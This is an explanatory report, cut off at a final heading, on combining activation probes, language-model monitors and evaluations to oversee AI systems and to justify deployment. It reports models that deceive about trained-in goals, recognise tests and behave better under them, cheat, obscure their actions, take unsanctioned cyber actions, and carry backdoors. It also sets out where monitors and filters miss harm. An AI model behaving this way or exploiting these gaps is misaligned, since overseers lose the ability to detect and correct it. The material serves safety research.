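A probe can sometimes help even when the text reveals the falsehood. Models developed in China often give false answers on politically sensitive subjects, and a text monitor with the same training may accept them. The probes detected such answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model tested. Claude Haiku 4.5 determined which answers were false, so a text monitor from another developer could also have caught them. The probe helps here by avoiding a blind spot that the model and its monitor share.

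None of these averages shows how often probes and text monitors miss the same harmful actions. Earlier comparisons don't settle this either. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite several in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, including *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim. They also cite one in which access to a model's internals did not help an AI agent that audits other models.

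The eighth model in the FAR.AI tests shows how probes, answers and behaviour can all mislead an overseer at once. Its trainers taught it to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider, to deny doing so, and to behave normally with users of the free version. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but flagged only 2% of its denials to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona with free users, one that may not "believe" it has the goal. An auditor who tested only the free version would see normal behaviour, a sincere-looking denial and a low probe score, and might count them as three separate reasons to trust the model.

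## How should monitors and probes be combined while an AI system is running?

A running agent may take thousands of actions a day, and an overseer often has only seconds to decide on each one. Probes are nearly free, language-model monitors cost money for each use, and human reviewers cost far more. The usual solution is a cascade, which checks a cheap signal first and a more expensive one only when the first is inconclusive.

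### Cascades of probes and monitors

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests a cascade for detecting conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. A probe scores every conversation. The system sends those with the least certain scores to a language-model monitor and averages the two scores. For the rest, it uses the probe's score alone.

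At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe alone detected 43% of high-stakes conversations, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor. Most cascades had a higher AUROC than either the probe or the monitor alone, even when the monitor was weaker than the probe, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. The exception was the strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B, for which adding the probe reduced computation but did not improve on the monitor's best result. One monitor performed as well when it read only 40% of the conversations as when it read all of them.

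This study chose the uncertain cases by rank, taking those whose probe scores were closest to the median. That worked on its test sets because half the conversations were high-stakes, which put the median near the boundary. If only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the same method would send the monitor ordinary, harmless actions. An operator therefore needs to define the uncertain range by score instead of rank.

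In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Google DeepMind combined a probe with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The cascade passes prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold and flags those it scores above an upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized language model, classifies the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Replacing Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro made the cascade more expensive but no more accurate.

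"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a miss. The error bars for most settings overlap, so the study is much better evidence that cascades save money than that they improve accuracy.

A cascade can't catch a harmful case that its first stage confidently passes. One of the Gemini probes, trained only on short prompts, missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of very long ones. Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, but as a second stage behind that probe, it would probably have received few of them. A redesigned probe, also trained on short prompts, missed 3% of the long attacks.

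Anthropic uses cascades to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of Anthropic's defences. The table shows how much computation each version uses relative to the oldest, how many serious vulnerabilities hired testers found in it, and what share of real traffic it refused.

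| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The first stage of a cascade runs on every exchange, so it can account for most of the compute even if it uses little per exchange. In the third system, the small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger one, but the larger one ran on only 10% of the traffic, so the small classifier accounted for 77% of the total. Using a probe as the first stage instead removes nearly all of that compute. According to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, the final system adds about 1% to the compute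 needed to run the model it protects.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the final system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, but the system flagged only 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, clearing more than 99% of those escalated. The probe can therefore raise more false alarms than would be tolerable if every alarm led to a refusal.

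For an escalated exchange, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's log-odds plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In the Gemini cascade, the language model's verdict replaces the probe's score instead. Keeping the probe's evidence is worthwhile if the two signals make different mistakes, and here they seem to. On attempts to get past the safeguards, the probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other. The probe and classifier together also let through fewer attacks than the pair of classifiers.

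The fall in vulnerabilities is less certain than the fall in cost. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final system, and five in 569,000 on the version before it. At the earlier rate, they would have found one or two in 198,000 attempts, so the apparent improvement could easily be luck.

### Spending a false-alarm budget

When a probe and a monitor disagree, the overseer must decide which disagreements to act on. Suppose each signal either flags an action or doesn't, and the overseer can act on at most 1% of harmless actions. The rates below are invented.

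| Result | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 55% | 0.4% | 138 |
| Only the probe flags | 15% | 1.6% | 9.4 |
| Only the monitor flags | 20% | 4.6% | 4.3 |
| Neither flags | 10% | 93.4% | 0.11 |

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the overseer should act first on the cases with the highest likelihood ratios. Acting on every case that both the monitor and the probe flag catches 55% of harmful actions and uses 0.4 percentage points of the budget. The remaining 0.6 points are enough to act on 37.5% of the cases that only the probe flags, which catches another 5.6% of harmful actions, for a total of about 61%. The overseer can choose these cases at random, but if the probe gives a graded score, choosing the highest-scoring ones will probably catch more.

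Either signal alone does much worse. The probe flags 70% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones, so the budget covers only half its flags, enough to catch 35% of harmful actions. The monitor flags 75% of harmful actions but also 5% of harmless ones, so the budget covers only a fifth of its flags, enough to catch 15% of harmful actions, less than half as many as with the probe.

Two simpler rules are "flag if any", which stops an action when either signal flags it, and "flag if all", which stops an action only when both signals flag it. "Flag if any" catches 90% of harmful actions but also stops 6.6% of harmless ones. If the overseer acted on a random share of these flags to stay within the 1% budget, it would catch less than 14% of harmful actions. "Flag if all" catches 55% and leaves more than half the budget unused. Each rule is the best choice at one particular budget, 6.6% for "flag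 if any" and 0.4% for "flag if all".

The false alarms in this example are correlated, so multiplying the separate likelihood ratios would give a double flag a ratio of 525 instead of 138. That would overstate the probability of harm, but the overseer would still stop the same actions because the four results stay in the same order.

At a 1% budget, a cascade in which the monitor reads only what the probe flags would catch as many harmful actions as running both signals on everything, because the overseer never acts on cases that only the monitor flags. The monitor would need to read only 2% of harmless actions. With a larger budget, the cases that only the monitor flags become worth stopping, but this cascade would miss them. It could catch at most 70% of harmful actions, while running both signals on everything could catch 90%.

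*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) uses a version of "flag if any" to check an agent's commands before they run. Rules examine each command, a language model can then judge the ambiguous ones, and the system keeps the more severe verdict. The language model can therefore add alarms but never clear one, whereas the classifier in Anthropic's cascade clears almost everything it receives. Keeping the more severe verdict makes sense for commands that could do irreversible damage, if the operator can tolerate the interruptions. If the language model doesn't respond, the system sends the command to review instead of assuming it is safe.

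The budget may have to cover the monitor as well as interruptions such as reviews. *Optimally Combining Probe Monitors and Black Box Monitors* gives an example in which a monitor call costs $1, a review costs $20 and the probe costs almost nothing. The overseer can spend an average of $1 per harmless output, so running the monitor on every output would leave no money for reviews.

The best strategy in this example calls the monitor only when the probe's score falls in a middle range, which happens for 19.6% of harmless outputs. That leaves about $0.80 per output, enough to review 4% of harmless outputs. Spending it on reviews of the outputs with the highest likelihood ratios catches 93.7% of harmful outputs. Outputs with very high probe scores go to review without a monitor call.

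To find this strategy, a computer tries different orders for the signals and different ranges for calling the next one. For each combination, it calculates how much money is left for reviews and how many harmful outputs those reviews would catch. This is practical for two to four monitors, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of monitors.

The 93.7% catch rate was measured on the same data used to determine the strategy, so it is probably too optimistic. The estimated likelihood ratios were also irregular enough that a higher suspicion score could make a review less likely. Smoothing the estimates fixed this and lowered the catch rate only to 93.2%. An overseer should usually accept that loss, because a rule that follows every irregularity in its training data is less likely to work on new cases.

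### Counting sources instead of votes

These calculations assume that the rates stay fixed, but an attacker can choose cases that make several monitors fail at once. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) studies this problem with an agent that proposes payments. Twelve monitors vote on each payment. Each monitor pairs one of four small language models with one of three sources: the invoice, the company's own record of the supplier, or the supplier's website.

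Monitors that read the same source were fooled together. In 99.9% of 3,120 attempted frauds, any monitors that wrongly approved the payment had all read the same source. Using the same language model made little difference. Across pairs of monitors, the rank correlation between failing together under attack and sharing a source was 0.70, compared with 0.01 for sharing a model.

Errors on ordinary payments did not predict which monitors would fail together under attack either (correlation −0.11), although the test included only 80 ordinary payments. An overseer who measures how monitors' errors correlate only on normal traffic could therefore badly misjudge which monitors can back each other up.

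Zanolini proposes approving a payment only if monitors that read at least two different sources approve it. Before testing this on new data, Zanolini registered the predictions and the criteria for success. The rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best rule that counted votes. Both approved 0.1% of frauds. In the test, attackers were trying to get most of the correct payments blocked, so both rules would probably block a smaller share in ordinary use.

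Counting sources helps because it can accept a payment with few approvals, as long as they come from monitors that read different sources. Four monitors read each source, so one false source can mislead all four, and a rule with equal votes must require at least five approvals to be safe. If an attack makes eight monitors reject a correct payment, only four approvals remain and the equal vote blocks it. The source rule still accepts the payment if those four monitors read at least two sources between them. Requiring every monitor to approve was far worse, blocking 98.5% of correct payments in an earlier round of the study.

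No rule based on the twelve verdicts could handle every attack in the test without approving a fraud or blocking a correct payment, although Zanolini had also predicted that one could. One attack left only two monitors that reliably approved correct payments, and both had read the invoice. A false invoice could produce the same two approvals for a fraud, so the verdicts were not enough to distinguish the fraud from a correct payment.

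Adding a fixed rule engine, which compares the payment's details with the company's record of the supplier, solved the problem for the attacks in the test. The attack on the language models did not affect this thirteenth monitor, so it provided an approval from another source. With it added, the source rule blocked 0.6% of correct payments, and the best vote count blocked 5.8%.

The source rule works only if the sources are independent. Two records that draw on the same database count as one. Even with independent records, an attacker who can falsify two of them can defeat the rule. Payments are also unusually easy to check, because account numbers and amounts either match or don't, but a proposed change to a program may have no separate record to check it against.

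Stronger monitors reduce the benefit of counting sources. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra resisted the attacks that had made small models block correct payments. When Zanolini used either of them to read the three sources, a simple two-out-of-three vote made no mistakes on the held-out cases. That vote already requires two sources, because each monitor reads a different one. However, Zanolini had developed most of these attacks against the small models, so attacks designed for the stronger ones might succeed more often.

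In the AI monitoring designs that Zanolini reviewed, nearly all the monitors read the same record of the agent's activity, so five such monitors count as only one source. Adding a probe may not provide a second one, because the monitored model computes its activations from the same input. To get a separate source, an overseer could check the agent's account of its work against server logs or test results that the agent can't alter.

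### Trust scores with hand-set weights

Some tools combine many checks into a single trust score, using weights their designers chose by judgement. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent from 0 to 100 on ten aspects of a completed task. Instruction integrity (whether the agent kept to the user's original request) and the correctness of its tools' output each have a weight of 15%. Security has a weight of 8%, and the other seven weights range from 6% to 10%.

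A weighted average can hide a severe failure in one area behind good results in others. Nag and colleagues therefore cap the total score at 30 if the score for security, consistency of behaviour, or faithfulness to the tools' output is 29.9 or lower.

An agent can fail against most kinds of attack and still avoid the cap. The security score is itself a weighted average over six kinds of attack, two weighted at 20% each and four at 15% each. Suppose an agent fails completely against both of the 20% attacks and two of the 15% ones, but scores perfectly on everything else. Its security score is 30, just high enough to avoid the cap, and its overall trust score is 94.4. If its security score were 0.1 points lower, the cap would reduce its trust score to 30.

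An agent that failed so badly would probably lose points elsewhere too, but the example shows that neither the weights nor the cap corresponds to a particular level of risk. Nag and colleagues acknowledge that the weights still need to be calibrated with data.

Their results show how much can depend on the cap. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 95.1 across nine tasks and GPT-5 averaged 80.6, but almost all of the difference comes from the two tasks where GPT-5 hit the cap. On the other seven, Claude averaged 95.6 and GPT-5 averaged 95.0. Each model attempted each task only once. Claude Sonnet 5 was also the judge, and Goel and colleagues found that language models tend to give higher marks to models that resemble them.

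The trust scores can also contradict AgentAudit's own labels. On an email task containing a malicious instruction, Claude scored 91 even though AgentAudit labeled it as having understood and obeyed the instruction. GPT-5 scored 30 even though AgentAudit labeled it safe because it had failed to understand the task. On a travel-planning task with no attack, AgentAudit gave both models scores of at least 90 but labeled them as having obeyed a malicious instruction. At least some of these scores or labels must be wrong, and changing the weights wouldn't fix that.

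To justify the weights, a designer would need many runs independently labelled for whether the agent caused harm. Logistic regression could then estimate how much each component adds to the prediction of harm when the others are known. This matters because hand-set weights could count one successful attack three times if it lowers the scores for instruction integrity, security and alignment. AgentAudit's 45 runs are too few to estimate ten weights reliably, especially as they cover only nine tasks.

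The designer should then test the fitted score on new agents and new kinds of task. The score should detect more harmful runs at the same false-alarm rate than simple alternatives, such as equal weights or the lowest component score. If other reasonable weights change the ranking of agents, the designer should report that.

Cunningham and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for combining a probe with a classifier. They set the threshold so that each combination refused 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, then measured how many attacks succeeded with different weights. Equal weights were close to the best. The combination looks slightly better than it is because they chose the best weights using the same attacks on which they reported the results, but the weights are still based on measured successes and failures.

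### Carrying a score through a long session

The overseer should set the threshold using whole sessions, because the false-alarm rate for single steps doesn't determine the rate for a whole session. One way is to record the highest score in each of many harmless sessions and set the threshold so that few of those scores exceed it.

This requires enough sessions that resemble the ones the system will handle later. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless cases. Certifying even a 10% false-alarm limit with 95% confidence takes 29, so the system did not set a threshold. In another test, thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 19% to 20% of new cases.

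The highest score can also miss harm that leaves only a little evidence at each step. Twenty independent steps with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would give a combined ratio of about 3,300, but no single step would look suspicious. A running total could catch such harm, but it has to count only the new evidence from each step, as with successive camera frames.

The trust decay used in continuous authentication is a poor fit for some of this evidence. A phone can discount an old face reading because someone else may have picked up the phone since. But an agent that read a file of passwords an hour ago may still have them. If it now sends a message to an unfamiliar address, the fact that it read the file is still just as relevant.

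Yang's system records the order of an agent's actions and checks for seven kinds of dangerous sequence, such as reading confidential data, encoding it and sending it elsewhere. Each step may be harmless alone, so a monitor that scores them separately could miss the pattern. However, the system detects only sequences that its designer anticipated.

A probe can instead learn what information to keep from earlier in the conversation. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built such a probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. It updates a small running summary of the conversation with every token, or fragment of text, and computes each new score from that summary and the current activations. They trained it on conversations divided into short, separately labeled chunks, so the score can rise when a user makes a harmful request, fall when the model refuses, and rise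 again if the model later starts to help.

The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks with the threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations. Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. The comparison may favour the probe, because language models produced the labels and the probe was trained on more than a million of them. Running the probe reduced the system's output speed by only 0.6% in one test, although it needed an extra processor.

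Letting suspicion scores fall is useful because one suspicious request shouldn't block everything a user does afterwards. But an overseer should keep a separate record of facts that remain relevant, such as which confidential files the agent has opened and which outside documents it has read. If the agent refuses a harmful request, its suspicion score can fall while that record stays unchanged. If a human reviewer decides that opening a confidential file was legitimate, the monitor should stop raising alarms about the file being opened but still check where its contents go.

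## How far can evaluations, monitoring and probe results together justify deploying a model?

A developer deciding whether to release a model has only one case to judge, while a bank scoring payments has many. The developer can't release the model repeatedly to measure how often disaster follows, and earlier models are an uncertain guide because they were less capable.

Most of the evidence for deploying a model is an absence of warning signs. The model passed its evaluations, the monitors found nothing serious during testing, and the probes gave low readings. These results are reassuring only if a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers would reject, would probably have failed at least one of these checks. The developer therefore has to estimate how often such a model would produce the same clean results, usually without a confirmed example to learn from.

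### What clean tests are worth

Suppose a misaligned model has a 30% chance of recognising all tests as tests and passing them. Otherwise, it passes each test with probability 50%, independently of the others. A safe model always passes. The probability that a misaligned model passes three tests is then

$$0.3+0.7\times 0.5^3=0.3875$$

Three clean results have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.3875, or about 2.6, in favour of safety. More tests shrink the second term towards zero but don't change the 0.3, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The last column below shows what a developer would calculate if they treated the tests as independent, each with the same 65% chance of passing a misaligned model.

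| Clean tests | Actual likelihood ratio | Ratio if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 74 |

If the developer initially thought there was a 10% chance that the model was misaligned, three clean tests reduce it to 4.1%, and more tests can't reduce it below 3.2%. A developer who assumed the tests were independent would put it at 0.15% after ten clean tests.

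Clean results also make it more likely that a model, if it is misaligned, is the kind that recognises tests, which is the hardest to catch. Before testing, a misaligned model has a 30% chance of being this kind. After it passes three tests, the chance is 77%, because most other misaligned models would have failed at least one.

A perfect record can even count against a model. Suppose safe models pass each test only 90% of the time, while a misaligned model that recognises tests always passes. The likelihood ratio in favour of safety then peaks at 1.9 after four clean tests, and after twelve the evidence slightly favours misalignment. Real tests are not this uniform, but a developer should ask why a new model makes none of the small mistakes that earlier ones made.

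Adding a different kind of signal can raise the ratio above the limit for tests of one kind. After three clean tests, a fourth of the same kind raises the ratio only from 2.6 to 2.9. A clean result from a signal that exposes half of misaligned models, whether or not they recognise tests, would double the ratio from 2.6 to 5.2. A probe might provide such a signal, but the FAR.AI model that behaved well for free users shows that a probe can fail in the same circumstances as a behavioural test.

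### Evidence that models recognise tests

The 30% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, one experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how a model can pass a test by recognising it. Researchers trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means, including cheating, then gave it coding tasks that invited cheating. When the prompt presented the task as a test for cheating, the model cheated significantly less, and its reasoning often stated that not cheating was the desired behaviour. The same framing made no significant difference to the model before this training.

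The model in the experiment had been deliberately altered and was told outright what the test was for. In ordinary testing, a model has to infer the test's purpose, and researchers can't always tell whether it has.

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos 5 illustrate how hard it is to justify deployment from evaluation results. The institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. When AISI later replayed the scenario, as described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less but more often wrote that they were being tested.

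The newer models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognising the scenario. Either would reduce attacks in the replay, so the improvement is weaker evidence of safety than if the models had shown no sign of recognising the test. A model that believes it is being tested won't necessarily behave well, either. If it mistakes a real situation for an exercise, it may do things it would otherwise avoid, although telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its rate of attack.

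Training can make a whole set of tests misleading even if the model never recognises that it is being tested. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. If a developer adjusts training until the model passes, later passes on similar tests are weak evidence about how the model will behave in situations the tests don't cover.

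### Training methods that fail together

A developer's initial estimate of the risk depends partly on how it trained the model. The developer may argue that several training methods each make misalignment unlikely. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether such methods would fail under the same conditions.

If ten safety techniques each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 1 in 10 billion. If their failures coincide perfectly, the probability is 1 in 10. Under the beta-factor model from reactor safety, if a tenth of failures are shared, the probability would be about 1 in 100, so the ten techniques together would be no better than one technique that fails 1% of the time.

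Dung and Mai compare seven techniques:

- learning from human ratings of the model's answers
- learning from another AI's ratings, guided by written principles
- debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge
- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model
- iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the combined results
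- representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty
- Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

Dung and Mai check each technique against seven general failure modes, conditions under which it has a non-negligible chance of failing. One is that developers are unwilling or unable to make the sacrifices safety requires, such as releasing a less capable product. Another is a sudden or extreme rise in AI capabilities, which could defeat techniques that previously worked. Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the techniques share many failure modes but also differ notably. They argue that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failure modes few others share over a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the rest.

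This comparison can't give a number to use in a deployment decision. It rests on argument instead of measured failures, and a failure mode that two techniques share may almost never occur. Some of the seven techniques also don't fit together. Debate and amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and alignment in the same process, whereas developers today usually add alignment training after the model has acquired most of its abilities. Dung and Mai exclude monitoring and safety evaluations, so their results don't show whether the tests would catch a training failure.

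They do cite one measured case of safety methods failing together. In a 2024 experiment, Hubinger and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model misbehave only when its prompt contained a particular trigger. Learning from human ratings, further training on good examples and training against attacks together did not remove the backdoor.

### Computing confidence in a safety case

A safety case sets out the whole argument for deployment, so a reader can see which conclusion depends on which evidence. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, describe it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, for a claim about a system's safety. Their example claim, that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", rests on two narrower claims, that the system wouldn't make attackers better at conventional cyberattacks and that it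 poses no risk of new kinds of attack. Further arguments and test results support each narrower claim.

To justify deployment, a developer can argue that the model can't cause serious harm, that controls such as monitors would prevent the harm, or that the model could cause harm but wouldn't. Tests of the model's abilities support the first argument, while behavioural tests and probes are more relevant to whether it would misbehave.

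Barrett and colleagues calculated confidence in two ways for a fragment of the cyber case with seven components, all of which had to hold. One method multiplies the probabilities that the components are true. The other, which they call "sum of doubts", adds up the probabilities that they are false and subtracts the total from 1. Under either method, a developer needs about 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the overall claim. With 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would be 70% by multiplication and 65% by the sum of doubts.

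Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could often reach 99.3% confidence on questions about the future, and a full safety case has many more than seven components. They caution that their figures assume the claims are independent. Relaxing that assumption can raise or lower confidence.

When every claim must hold, overlap between the claims raises overall confidence. If seven claims rest on the same data set and are all true or all false together, 95% confidence in each gives 95% confidence in all seven. Multiplying the seven confidences would give only about 70%. Subtracting the seven 5% doubts from 100% gives 65%, the lowest overall confidence that any pattern of dependence allows, so a cautious developer can use that figure without knowing how the claims are related.

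Overlap between arguments weakens the case for deployment when either argument alone is meant to support the conclusion. Suppose a developer is 90% confident that a model can't carry out a serious attack, and 90% confident that its monitors would stop one. If the two arguments fail independently, at least one holds with 99% probability. But both may rely on tests in which the model was supposed to try its hardest to carry out an attack or evade the monitors. Suppose there is a 5% chance that it held back in both kinds of test, which would defeat both arguments, and that they otherwise fail independently. The probability that at least one holds is then only 94.7%, and the chance that both fail is more than five times the 1% calculated by assuming full independence.

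A different problem arises when the same people assess every component, because they may overestimate all of them. If a team puts its confidence in each of the seven components at 99.3% when the right figure is 97%, its confidence in the whole should be about 81%, not 95%. Adding up the doubts about each component doesn't correct this error, because those doubts are based on the same inflated figures.

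Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside challengers look for flaws. They also propose using several language models in place of the experts who estimate the probabilities, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. But language models on a panel make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement may reflect a shared misjudgement.

A developer can also gain confidence by making a weaker claim. For example, it may be unable to show that a model poses no cyber risk, but able to show that damage above a stated amount has at most a stated probability. Unlike car electronics and aircraft software, the most advanced AI systems have no established standard for how much confidence is enough. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether any practical method could provide the confidence that catastrophic harms would require.

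### How Anthropic combines its evidence

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by 15 July, including Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", a slightly more capable model for internal use only. Its section on misalignment considers whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation could, for example, sabotage safety research, plant hidden weaknesses in code or copy itself to computers outside the developer's control.

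The report divides the risk into three parts: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that affects the model's behaviour across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. Each part is a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it does × share of that harm left unprevented

Anthropic judges most of these quantities in words. The table gives its main conclusions and the evidence for them.

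| Subject | Anthropic's judgement | Main support |
|---|---|---|
| Strong abilities to misbehave covertly | Unlikely | Models did badly when they had to reason or act without leaving signs |
| Harm from known misalignment | Low | Observed misbehaviour seemed to serve the assigned task |
| Unknown severe misalignment across many situations | Very unlikely | Earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned models, the training process and alignment tests |
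| Harm from unknown severe misalignment in particular contexts | Low, with less confidence | Similar evidence, and the difficulty of causing a catastrophe |
| Preventing catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely | A model would need repeated attempts, and monitors would probably catch one |
| Preventing catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment across many situations | Somewhat likely | Partly the models' limited covert abilities |

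Much of the rest of the case depends on the judgement about covert abilities. The lack of any sign of serious misalignment in earlier models, tests and monitored use is good evidence that there is none if models can't misbehave covertly, but all of those results become much weaker evidence at once if they can. Anthropic acknowledges this dependence, as Zvi notes, and lists among the report's limitations that covert abilities and test recognition may be greater than it believes.

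Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 separately claims that the model could not undermine the tests of its alignment, partly because it was unreliable on complex tasks. Anthropic wrote that it did not believe the deception abilities of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, "rise to the level of invalidating our evidence". It also disclosed that this model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and that earlier versions of it had in rare cases obscured what they were doing. Anthropic considered this behavior undesirable, but not a sign of a significantly higher risk of seriously harmful actions.

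The product formula is exact only if each factor takes the earlier ones as given. The developer must therefore estimate how much harm the safeguards would prevent from a misaligned model that has already passed every test. Suppose monitors would prevent 90% of the harm from an ordinary misaligned model but only 20% from one that recognises tests. If the chance that a misaligned model recognises tests is 30%, as originally assumed, the monitors would prevent 69% of the harm on average. After three clean tests, that chance rises to 77%, and the monitors would prevent only 36%. Zvi makes the same objection, arguing that if misalignment across many situations exists, it has gone undetected and is therefore unlikely to be mitigated. Anthropic's "somewhat likely" is a weaker claim than it makes about the other kinds of misalignment, but Zvi still considers it too strong.

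The claim that monitors would catch a repeat offender depends on what they read. According to passages Zvi quotes, one monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.6, reads the model's output, including its reasoning, for most internal users. It covers all of this traffic from the most common agent software and 5% of certain other tool-using traffic. A second monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, also reads the prompts, but only for a quarter of the cases where an agent might take an important action. Another stage removes likely false alarms, and people review about 50 of the remaining cases a week.

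That further stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also removed most of the true alarms. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of harmful sessions and the next stage discards 60% of those. Then 36% of harmful sessions reach a reviewer. If whether one session reaches a reviewer is independent of the others, a model that misbehaves in ten sessions has only a 1.2% chance of escaping review. But if the stage always discards the same kind of misbehaviour, a model that misbehaves only in that way would escape every time.

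Anthropic discloses that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict some of the gaps in monitoring coverage, and that there are simple ways to switch the monitoring off. It also says that its models didn't mention these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. This is some evidence that the models don't know about them, but a model planning to use the gaps would also have left them out.

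A search can also miss incidents because it doesn't cover the right records. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cyber tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The test instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The scan overlooked another set of tests with the same fault (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). Anthropic came across those records in August while preparing material for METR, and found a fourth incident, from January.

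Anthropic then searched about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. The lack of further serious incidents is much better evidence this second time, because the search covered far more and found all the known cases again, although it still relied on Claude to judge Claude's conduct.

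Anthropic rated the overall risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. It cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, but said that its arguments alone probably still supported "very low". Zvi was less persuaded and leaned towards "medium". Neither scale has a numerical definition, so the disagreement is hard to settle. Raising the rating to allow for errors in the argument was still sensible, because a calculation that assumes the model of the risk is right can't include the chance that it's wrong.

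### Outside reviews

In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) concluded that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

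Anthropic and the reviewers therefore agree less than their matching verdicts of "low" suggest. Anthropic's case relies on several kinds of reassurance, while the reviewers gave most weight to one, that the model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. This reassurance holds whatever the model's aims, but only until a more capable model replaces it.

The review also isn't fully separate evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so any mistake in Anthropic's measurements could affect the conclusions of both the report and the review. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions during that process. Their main contribution was to check whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, which readers of the public version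 could only partly do.

A review is worth more when the reviewer has evidence of its own. METR (2026) had earlier examined Anthropic's February claim that the risk of catastrophe from models automating research and development was very low. It found the report's evidence inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed with the claim if it had relied on that evidence alone. That evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of such automation, suggested that the model wasn't capable of it.

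METR examined the equivalent section of the August report with access to extensive non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The access strengthened the reviewers' evidence, but the public did not see most of what they found most informative. Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence that METR says was often open to several interpretations.

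### When a model holds back

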